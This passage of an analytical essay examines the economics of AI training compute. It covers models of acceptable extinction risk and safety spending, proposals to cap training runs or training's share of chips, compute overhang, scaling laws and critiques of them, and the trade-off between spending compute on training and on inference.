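where *m* is the share of people who die each year and 0.01 is the discount rate after allowing for births. Without AI, *m* is 1% and the future is worth 325. With AI, it's worth 341.7 if humanity survives. The gamble pays off if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7, or 4.9%.

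If AI also leads to medical advances that halve the death rate, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years and the future is worth 458. The highest acceptable risk then rises to 29%.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
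| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

For people with γ of 2 or 3, infinite wealth is worth hardly any more risk than 10% growth, because they already have most of the benefit that wealth can bring. Longer life is different because dying in a catastrophe and dying of cancer both cost a person the rest of their life, so in the model a lower risk of one can directly offset a higher risk of the other.

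This treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction would be much worse, and they should accept less risk than the table gives. Caring more about future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, but raises it if AI would also help future generations live longer.

Jones also compares AI now with no AI ever, but most people who want to slow training would accept AI later. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post that extends his model, adds the option of pausing first. The original results contained a coding error, and the corrected version, released in August 2025, finds that a pause is best in some cases.

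We can also use Jones's numbers to calculate how far a delay must lower the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. Suppose that γ is 2, AI would halve the death rate, and going ahead now carries a 10% chance of extinction. Going ahead is worth 0.9 × 458, or about 412. Waiting a year is worth 6 for the year itself, plus 449 times the chance of surviving afterwards. Waiting is therefore better if it lowers the risk below about 9.5%.

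A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than about half a percentage point. Most of the harm from waiting falls on the 0.5% of people who die during the year and would have lived if AI had already halved the death rate. These deaths are a serious objection to the view that delay does no harm, but a year in which researchers made real progress on safety could easily reduce the risk by enough to outweigh them.

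### Paying to reduce the risk

In later work, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes it for granted that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. At the best level of spending,

spending on safety ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption and puts it at about 180, based on the $10 million that American government agencies typically assign to a life. If the risk is 1%, as Jones assumes, and effectiveness is only 0.01, spending should be 1.8% of consumption.

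In his full model, the best estimate of optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. In 10 million simulations with different inputs, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was justified in 65% of the simulations, and spending nothing was best in 33%. He counts only people alive today in these estimates.

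For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

An average of 8.1% of GDP would be about $2.4 trillion a year in the United States, more than twice what the whole world was spending on AI hardware and buildings in 2026. Safety research probably couldn't use that much money well. The weakest input is how effective the spending would be, because nobody has tried anything on this scale. If spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the avoidable risk instead of half, the best amount falls from 15.8% to 7.2%. If money is five times less effective than Jones assumes, the best amount is zero.

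Using more computing for safety research doesn't necessarily mean training less. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan finds that developers could take the extra computing from customers and keep capability research on schedule. If customers gave up 11.5% of their services during the race, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%. Allowing cuts to capability research as well would lower that chance by less than one additional percentage point, provided customers' losses stayed within the same limit and no milestone came more than a year late.

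Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research. The tax would discourage training. But a simple chip tax would fall just as heavily on chips used to answer customers' questions, and those chips aren't the main worry in either the racing or the catastrophe argument.

### Capping the size of a training run

Some proposals would limit training directly. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked developers to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a draft treaty that borrowed from existing agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons.

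The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models.

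A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes one five-hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Together, all the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 could complete it in under two minutes, and it would cost less than $1 million at the rental price and utilisation assumed earlier.

The agreement would also require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents to keep them in a monitored facility. At 30% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take 12 days to reach the monitoring threshold and more than three years to reach the ban threshold. Someone with so few chips could therefore break the monitoring rule without anyone noticing, but would find it hard to pass the ban threshold.

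A fixed cap gets weaker as methods improve. If algorithms keep getting three times more efficient each year, then in three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, which is more than GPT-4's training used. This is why Scher and colleagues would also ban some AI research and rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. The research ban would be much harder to enforce than limits on chips, which are large, expensive and made in a few factories, because ideas can be shared by email. It would also stop some useful work unrelated to dangerous AI. However, researchers with fewer chips for experiments would probably improve algorithms more slowly.

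The MIRI researchers acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI, hurt the industry and end America's lead. They think the plan is still justified because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone who accepts Jones's higher cutoffs or thinks the risk is 1% would disagree.

### Capping the share of computing

Limiting the size of each training run does not limit the share of the world's computing that goes to training. Under the 10²⁴ FLOP cap alone, developers could still use every AI chip operating at the end of 2025 for training, enough for about 300,000 separate runs a year.

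By contrast, a share cap that limited training to 5% of those chips would let one developer spend a year using the whole allowance on a single run 30 times the size of Grok 4's. The allowance would also grow as companies installed more chips. At the growth rate Epoch AI reported in late 2026, it would be 2.6 times as large a year later.

The racing argument supports capping training's share of computing rather than the size of each run, because developers who can't use more computing on one giant run may use it on experiments and many smaller runs. The catastrophe argument could support either limit. If the danger comes from a single model being too capable, the size of the run matters most. If it comes from AI capabilities improving faster than people can make them safe, all research computing matters, and a limit on final runs leaves most of it unrestricted.

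Many of the 2026 proposals to "pace" AI are closer to a share cap. As Gan describes it, the AI Futures Project wants minimum shares of computing for customers and for safety research that outsiders can check, along with a monthly ceiling on risk. The group, which published *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* in November 2026, also called for developers to disclose verified figures on their computing use, which it described as "a promising first step toward pacing the frontier".

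The Institute for Progress, a think tank, prefers a conditional rule. Governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set a threshold for each. If developers crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage them to move computing and staff into serving customers, building new applications or making AI safer. This would avoid slowing research that turns out to be harmless, but it would work only if someone could detect the danger in time.

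In his September 2026 essay, Amodei argued that the time gained from slower development should be used for safety research. In Gan's model, delay helps under only one condition, and this proposal fits it. Slowing development also gives up less than stopping AI altogether, since the chips would keep doing useful work.

### Unused chips and sudden jumps

Holding back training might only postpone its risks. While a cap is in force, companies keep making chips, and when it ends, someone can use them all at once. People call this stock of unused training capacity a compute overhang. Sam Altman used the idea in February 2023 to argue that building AGI sooner could be safer, because fewer chips would be available for a sudden leap in AI capabilities.

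Suppose a cap holds the largest training run at its present size for three years while the stock of chips grows by a factor of 2.6 each year. When the cap ends, a developer with the same share of the chips as before could do a run nearly 18 times larger. If algorithms had also become three times more efficient each year, effective training compute would jump almost 500-fold. Without a cap, developers would have trained several intermediate models and had a chance to learn from each.

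Scott Alexander pointed out that Altman undercut this argument a year later by seeking $7 trillion to make more chips. Training as much as possible today keeps progress gradual only if the supply of chips grows slowly, and a huge expansion would create the jump that Altman had warned about. By 2025, when the stock of AI chips tripled, slow growth in supply was no longer limiting developers.

An overhang can exist even when no chips are idle. Anthropic's prospectus, which Gan quotes, describes the company's computing as "a single, fungible pool", meaning that it can move chips from serving customers to training. A cap on training's share of computing would therefore leave an overhang too, but it would be smaller if the rule ended in stages.

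The overhang does shorten the delay. In Gan's race model, a developer that cuts its research share from 50% to 25% finishes only about four months later, because its stock of chips keeps growing. Slower research still lowers the risk in his main scenario, because those months add to safety knowledge. The overhang argument is strongest against a cap that ends suddenly after several years in which nobody learned much.

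### Rivals who keep going

Any developer or country that slows down alone risks losing its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the rule elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. These estimates don't measure how long the world would be safe, because a developer could catch up with today's models without building something catastrophic.

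In Gan's model, one developer limiting itself achieves only 27% of what the same limit would achieve as a common rule for all three. Open publication works much better. If every developer published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. But real companies would keep some discoveries secret, and the ones they published would also help foreign rivals.

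*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that countries should not race to build AGI first, because racing makes a catastrophe more likely, including a nuclear one, and the winner might not gain the overwhelming advantage it hopes for. A country that mainly wants to stop a rival from gaining that advantage could do so through an agreement that neither will build AGI.

That is a good argument for seeking an agreement, but it doesn't show that a country should stop without one. Whether a deal could last depends largely on how quickly each side could catch the other cheating, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Large data centres are easier to find than secret research, so a limit on chips has a better chance of lasting than most agreements about software.

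Governments and developers haven't gone that far. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and outside audits. Gan notes that it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. In his model, even if the accord led developers to raise their safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%, because they would also race faster. Adding a common limit on speed would reduce it to 4%.

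## What more training compute buys

How much training is worth paying for depends on how much a model improves when a developer trains it with ten times as much computing. Anyone who argues for spending trillions, for leaving the amount to customers or for a cap needs to estimate that improvement. Researchers have measured it precisely only for the error a model makes when it predicts text, but this error is a poor guide to what the model is worth.

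### Scaling laws

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The error, or loss, is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. A scaling law describes how this error falls as developers use more computing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual form:

*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *A* × *C*^(−α)

*L* is the error and *C* is training compute. *L*∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is reducible error, and α controls how quickly it falls as *C* grows.

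Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published the law that made scaling famous. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found an α of 0.05. Their formula had no floor, so it applies to the whole error:

10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, so ten times the computing cuts error by 11%

2^(1 ÷ 0.05) = 2²⁰, so halving the error takes about a million times the computing

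They knew that the error would have to level off before it reached zero, but they saw no sign of this in their data.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and used a formula with a floor, *E*:

error = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^*a* + *B* ÷ *D*^*b*

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP. If a developer splits its computing optimally between *N* and *D*, reducible error is proportional to computing raised to the power −*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*). The original constants make this exponent −0.155. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had distorted the published constants. Their corrected values give an exponent of −0.178.

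With these exponents, ten times as much computing cuts reducible error by 30% to 34%, and halving that error takes 50 to 90 times as much. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) shows that this result is roughly consistent with the earlier one from Kaplan and colleagues, despite the earlier figure of a million times. Kaplan and colleagues left some parameters out of their count, studied small models and had no floor for error in their formula. When Pearce and Song imitated those choices using the later law, they got an exponent close to the earlier one.

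The later law doesn't really predict greater gains from more computing, because under it, computing can reduce only a small part of the total error. The table applies the corrected constants to several amounts of computing. The last column shows the geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the right token.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Used for | Reducible error | Total error | Probability of the right token |
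|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²¹ | GPT-2 | 0.38 | 2.20 | 11.1% |
| 3 × 10²³ | GPT-3 | 0.18 | 1.99 | 13.6% |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 | 0.08 | 1.90 | 14.9% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 0.05 | 1.86 | 15.5% |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | Ten times Grok 4 | 0.03 | 1.85 | 15.8% |
| Unlimited | | 0 | 1.82 | 16.3% |

These figures are what the law predicts for a model that makes the best use of the same amount of computing for text prediction, not measurements of the models named. The lower rows go far beyond the runs used to fit the law. According to *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), scaling laws stop being informative once a model gets close enough to the floor. It also isn't clear why the error follows a power law, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out, so we have no theory for judging how far to trust the curve.

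### Is scaling inefficient?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the scaling laws should have impressed people much less than they did, because the gains they describe are predictable but poor. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he defines accuracy as one divided by the error. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, accuracy grows as the twentieth root of computing, so doubling accuracy takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much computing. The resources needed for problems that computer scientists consider manageable rarely grow faster than the third power of the problem's size, but here the computing needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy.

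His arithmetic is right for the 2020 law. But he told 80,000 Hours in an interview that each halving of the *remaining* error takes a million times as much computing, which isn't true of either reducible or total error under the later laws. Under those laws, halving the reducible error takes 50 to 90 times as much computing, and total error can't be halved once it is less than twice the floor.

A small fall in a model's average error can make it much more useful. Most tokens in a text are either easy or nearly impossible to guess, so a model can get much better at the few that require understanding while its average error barely changes. In a long proof, for example, a wrong step may involve only one or two tokens but still invalidate the whole proof.

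As a test, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computing as an earlier one, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much text. By the corrected formula, that change lowers total error by only about 1.3% (taking Gopher's training text as 300 billion tokens and Chinchilla's as 1.4 trillion). Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher. By the same formula, Gopher would have needed more than twice as much computing to match Chinchilla's error without changing how it was trained.

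A model's prediction error can also fall without anyone benefiting. Ord imagines training a model on Wikipedia and then on an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its error would keep falling, but it would learn nothing useful from the rhymes. He suspects that training a model on more Reddit comments, when it has already been trained on most books, is a milder case of the same thing.

Ord accepts that value may grow much faster than accuracy. He thinks scaling attracted supporters because a rich company could afford thousands of times more computing than any earlier project had used, and AI that could do most human work would repay even that. He argues that each further step has to be far more valuable than the last because it costs far more, but he does not claim that developers have wasted their money.

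OpenAI claims that better models bring in the revenue that pays for more computing. It published two charts in which its computing and its revenue both roughly tripled every year. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord replies that revenue would then rise in direct proportion to computing, which would be a strange coincidence given how many other things affect sales. He thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much computing OpenAI can buy. If so, ten times as much computing in one of those years wouldn't have brought ten times the revenue.

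Ben West, who raised the charts in that discussion, thinks it is too simple to value the tasks that models complete at a constant hourly human wage. Under that assumption, a task that takes people twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, so it can't justify more than twice the computing cost. West is probably right. An assistant that can finish a week's project alone may be worth more than one that does five separate days of work, because nobody has to plan, check and combine the pieces. Neither he nor Ord has good data on how much more.

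### Reinforcement learning

Since 2024, developers have also used a lot of reinforcement learning, a second kind of training in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check. This training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. The first stage, in which the model learns to predict text, is now usually called pretraining.

Ord argues that reinforcement learning scales even worse. He uses OpenAI's published charts of how o1, its first reasoning model, scored on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%. At roughly that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much compute. The charts for o1's successor, o3, are similar. A 10,000-fold increase raised its score from about 26% to 88%.

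The early gains were still a bargain because developers had started with so little. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing as pretraining. Increasing it tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1, or by 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, as a chart from xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11:

(1 + 10) ÷ (1 + 1) = 5.5 times the computing

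Each GPT generation took about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Ord estimates that getting the same improvement from reinforcement learning would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute, which nobody could pay for.

The figure of a million is much less certain than the arithmetic above. Ord converts pretraining into longer answers and then converts those into reinforcement learning, so small errors in either conversion could change the result by a factor of ten or more. OpenAI also removed the numbers from the computing axis of its o1 charts, and xAI's chart for Grok 4 had none either. AIME scores can't go above 100%, so they are a bad measure of what very large increases in compute would achieve.

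Some of Ord's readers replied that reinforcement learning for language models was new and that researchers would find better methods. They pointed to work by Khatri and colleagues, in which simple methods stopped improving but a more careful one kept improving predictably. This is a fair reason not to treat Ord's exchange rate as permanent, but it doesn't answer his main complaint, because predictable improvement can still take a great deal of compute.

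Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Ord thinks benchmark scores have become less representative because developers train hardest on the kinds of problems that benchmarks contain. Ten times as much training may greatly improve a model's programming, with much smaller gains on tasks that are hard to grade.

### What 2025 and 2026 show

GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, was a fairly direct test of more pretraining. It used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

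The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, used Meta's eight Llama 3 models to estimate what more pretraining should achieve. The models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months, so methods had little time to improve between them. Extending the trend from GPT-4, tmychow found that GPT-4.5 did as well as expected or better. It was still a disappointing product because developers had found cheaper ways to get the same improvement.

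GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer calculates that continuing the earlier pattern of scaling would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the decrease to OpenAI's focus on the training that follows pretraining.

The comparison covers only the final training run, so it doesn't show that OpenAI got a better model for less computing overall. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Including experiments, developing GPT-5 probably took more computing, and the final run had become a worse measure of the computing needed to develop a model.

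Capabilities kept rising during this change. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The best score had risen 16 points in just over a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for the period since September 2024.

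This doesn't refute Ord. In February 2026, he predicted that scaling would become about half as important to AI progress as it had been since 2020, but he expected an appreciable slowdown only from 2027. He thought developers had room for perhaps two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning.

It is also hard to tell how much of the 2026 improvement came from scale. Epoch AI's claim that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5 was a forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which doesn't separate the effect of a larger training run from that of better methods. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Anthropic's Mythos is one of the first models large enough to make good use of 10²⁷ FLOP, but that guess is based on the model's likely size and isn't an estimate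 of the compute Anthropic used. Without better figures, nobody can tell whether Astra or Fable shows a high return on training compute.

Growth in spending gives a rough upper limit on what more training compute buys. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. At those rates, spending grows tenfold in 1.7 to 2.1 years, and the best score on the index rises by 23 to 29 points in that time. GPT-4 scored about 126, so tenfold spending would buy at most an improvement like the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The true gain from training compute is probably smaller, because this calculation credits spending with the gains from new ideas and better chips.

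The next tenfold increase may also improve models less than the last one did. The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* describes a hypothetical 2031 model with 11 times the pretraining compute of a 2028 one. It predicts that the gap between them will be only about as large as the gap between Mythos 5 and the average of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, partly because of a shortage of text. This is one writer's guess, and a gap that size would still be a noticeable improvement.

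Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, is more optimistic. It expects the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times as much training compute as the largest of 2025, and finds that once models begin to improve at a task, more scale usually brings further improvement. It can't predict when models will begin to improve at a new task. Its example of a task on which models had made little progress was proving a substantial new mathematical theorem without help. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that Astra had helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. That isn't quite the same achievement, but it shows how quickly an assessment of what models struggle with can go out of date.

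### Better methods

Developers can also improve a model through better methods, without using more compute. Ord uses Epoch AI's estimate that efficiency triples each year. If training compute also quadruples each year, effective compute, which is the product of the two, grows twelvefold. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for about 40% of that growth.

Other estimates go as high as 60-fold a year. At that rate, better methods would account for three quarters of the growth. The estimates measure different things. Some compare training methods on the same text and measure how much less computing the newer one needs to reach the same error. These are usually low. Others measure how much less computing a new model used than an older one with the same benchmark score. These are higher, because the new model may also have learned from better data or from a larger model's answers. The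 second kind of estimate is useful for predicting when a small company can copy today's leaders, but less useful for predicting how fast the leaders can advance.

Ord doesn't think better methods change the basic problem. If a method makes all training three times more efficient, the next improvement still takes the same multiple of computing, just from a lower starting point. Some advances work this way, but others bring larger gains at larger scales. MIT's FutureTech group compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

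If the trend between those two points continued to 10²³ FLOP, the transformer would be more than 10,000 times as efficient. That figure deserves little weight because the extrapolation covers more than six powers of ten, but the two points still show the transformer's advantage growing with compute. A researcher who could run only tiny experiments would have badly underestimated it. Finding good methods may therefore take a lot of computing, which helps explain why OpenAI uses so much of its own for experiments. For this reason, Epoch AI considers better methods and more computing closely linked, though it calls this a key uncertainty.

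Greater efficiency can make developers use less computing or more. Suppose methods become three times as efficient, and a developer keeps adding computing to a training run until the last dollar only just pays for itself. The best amount of computing then depends on how value rises with effective compute:

| What the developer gains from more effective compute | Best amount of computing after the improvement |
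|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a fixed level of ability | One third as much |
| Value in proportion to the fall in prediction error (exponent −0.178) | 15% less |
| The same extra value from each tenfold increase | No change |
| Value in proportion to the square root of effective compute | Three times as much |

A company that only wants a model to sort its emails is in the first row, and better methods will save it money. The leading developers behave as if they were in the last row, since they have increased their spending as their methods improved. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown much faster than its computing costs, which suggests that they may be right. But its revenue also depends on better products and on how quickly businesses adopt AI, so its revenue growth doesn't show what the next training run will earn.

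## How to divide chips between training models and running them

A trained model earns no money until someone runs it, so some chips would go to running models even if all the world's chips were used for AI. A developer with a fixed number of chips has to choose between training a better model and running more copies of the one it has. The right balance depends mainly on how well extra training can replace extra inference.

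### Train once, deploy many

A developer that trains one model can run as many copies as it has chips for, whereas a company that trains one engineer gets only one engineer. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips and running one copy takes a few dozen, so it makes sense to spend far more on training a model than on training a person. *Train once, deploy many* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) expresses this as a formula.

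Let *T* be the computing used to train a model and *I* the computing used to run it. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that with a given model, doubling *I* doubles output, because twice as many copies do twice as much work. They also assume that a developer can divide *T* by any factor *x* and still get the same output if it multiplies *I* by *x*^*c*. These two assumptions allow only one kind of formula:

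output ∝ *I* × *T*^*c*

The exponent *c* measures how well training replaces inference. If *c* is 1, a model trained with ten times as much computing needs a tenth as much inference to do the same work. If *c* is 0.5, it needs about a third as much.

Now suppose the developer has a fixed total and uses a fraction *s* of it for training. Output is proportional to (1 − *s*) × *s*^*c*. Moving a little computing from inference to training reduces *I* at a rate of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) and raises *T*^*c* at a rate of *c* ÷ *s*. Output is highest when the two rates are equal:

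*c* ÷ *s* = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), so *s* = *c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

| *c* | Best share for training | Output from twice as many chips | Output with an even split, compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 2.4 times | 79% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 2.8 times | 92% |
| 1 | 50% | 4 times | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 8 times | 84% |

The best share doesn't depend on how many chips a developer has, so the formula gives no reason for training's share to rise just because the world has more chips. As the last column shows, a developer that doesn't know *c* loses fairly little by splitting its chips evenly.

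Doubling all the chips more than doubles output because the developer can double both *T* and *I*, which multiplies output by 2^(1 + *c*). In an example from Epoch AI, *c* is 1 and a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and 10²⁶ to run it. Doubling either amount alone doubles output, while doubling both gives four times the output for twice the computing.

By the same arithmetic, splitting chips among rivals lowers total output. Five equal developers, each training its own model, would together produce a fifth of what one developer with all their chips could if *c* is 1, and two thirds if *c* is 0.25.

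Returns can't increase like this forever. A computer needs at least about one operation to produce a word, however good the model is, and at some point more training stops helping with a given task. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the formula to hold for some number of doublings before it breaks down. They also imagine an economy in which AI makes all the chips and uses them to make more, and find that its growth keeps accelerating. That result is more useful as an illustration than as a forecast because it assumes that chips never wear out and training never goes out of date.

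### How well training replaces inference

Ege Erdil had already found the same division by a different method in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. He asked how a developer could reach a given level of performance with the least computing. Suppose a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for inference. If *c* is 1, it could use 10 for each instead. Users would notice no difference, and the total would fall from 101 zettaFLOP to 20.

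He also tried setting *c* to 2, with a total of 300 zettaFLOP. If the developer starts from an even split, it can use 26% more for training and 37% less for inference without changing performance, which lowers the total to 283. If it starts with 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same change raises the total to 315, because that split was already the best.

Erdil concluded that training and inference should use roughly similar amounts of compute. One would use ten times as much as the other only if *c* were below 0.1 or above 10. As a rough check, he used Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were then training models on about 10 trillion tokens, and processing a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference. By this estimate, training and inference used about the same amount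 of compute, although the comparison sets a year of inference against a single training run and ignores differences between the models OpenAI was running.

The evidence for *c* comes mostly from *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which studies several ways to exchange training compute for inference compute without changing performance. The last two columns below follow from the exchange rates it reports.

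| Method | Exchange | Implied *c* | Best share for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller language model on more text | 16 times the training for a fifth of the inference | 0.6 | 37% |
| Search in the board game Hex, strong play | 40 times the training for a thirteenth of the inference | 0.7 | 41% |
| Removing unneeded parameters from an image model | 5 times the training for a tenth of the inference | 1.4 | 59% |
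| Generating many answers to coding problems and choosing among them | 32 times the inference for a tenth of the training | 1.5 | 60% |
| Search in Hex, weaker play | 40 times the inference for a tenth of the training | 1.6 | 62% |
| Generating many answers that a computer can check cheaply | a million times the inference for a thousandth of the training | 2 | 67% |

These results support using between one third and two thirds of chips for training. But some come from board games and image models, and all predate the reasoning models that developers now sell. The last row applies only to unusual tasks, such as formal proofs, where failed attempts do little harm.

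The value of *c* also changes as a developer shifts further toward training or toward inference. Under the corrected scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues, a developer that starts with the best model for its training budget can match that model's performance with one half the size, which takes half as much computing to run, by using only 26% more computing for training. Halving the size again brings the total to 4.6 times the original training computing. Below about a seventh of the original size, a model can't match the original however much text it is trained on. The first halving implies a *c* of 3 and the second a *c* of only 0.5, so a developer should take the first step almost regardless of how many customers it has, but the second only if it expects to use a lot more computing for inference than for training.

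### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes one training run, but developers also run many experiments. An experiment that finds a better method works like an increase in *T*, and its benefits can carry over to later models. No good estimate exists of how much an average experiment adds, so developers can't use the formula to decide how many to run.

Models also go out of date. Suppose a developer trains each model in one period, sells it in the next and then replaces it, and that its revenue is proportional to output. A chip that it moves to training reduces today's revenue and raises the next period's. The best division becomes

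training ÷ inference = *c* × *w*

where *w* is the next period's revenue divided by this period's, after discounting. With *c* at 0.5, training should get a third of the chips if revenue is steady and 60% if revenue triples. By the figures in Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 3.6 times that of the first. A developer that expected this to continue should put 64% of its chips into training even with *c* at 0.5. If a rival's release would leave the next model with few buyers, *w* falls and the developer should train less.

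A developer also needs money now to pay its bills. If investors won't cover any shortfall, it has to serve more customers than is optimal under the formula. Erdil mentions other complications, including that inference may need faster memory than training does and that developers can't know how much demand a model will attract.

The formula also treats every unit of output as equally valuable, while real customers pay less for each extra unit. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, include this. In their model, a single developer sells *t* tokens at a price that rises with the model's quality and falls with *t*. If the model has *n* parameters, the developer trains it on *d* tokens, and a dollar buys *E* FLOP, then

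profit = price × *t* − (6*nd* + 2*nt*) ÷ *E*

Training therefore costs as much as inference when the developer sells three tokens for every token it trained on.

Hao and Merrill find that the growth in training spending is hard to justify unless customers value quality highly. If the most a customer would pay rises with the logarithm of quality, developers already spend more on training than would maximise profit. Current spending makes sense if that price rises almost in proportion to quality. If developers run short of text, the best amount to spend on training falls as chips improve, because the same training run becomes cheaper and there is no more text to justify a larger one.

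This is a useful warning, but not strong evidence that developers are overspending on training. Hao and Merrill measure quality by how well a model predicts text, which is a poor guide to what the model is worth. The hypothetical developer in their paper also has no competitors, so it never has to train a new model just to keep its customers.

### How developers actually divide their computing

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. The figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. The documents list $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, so it doubled the research figure. The total leaves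 out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its computing about evenly between developing models and running them.

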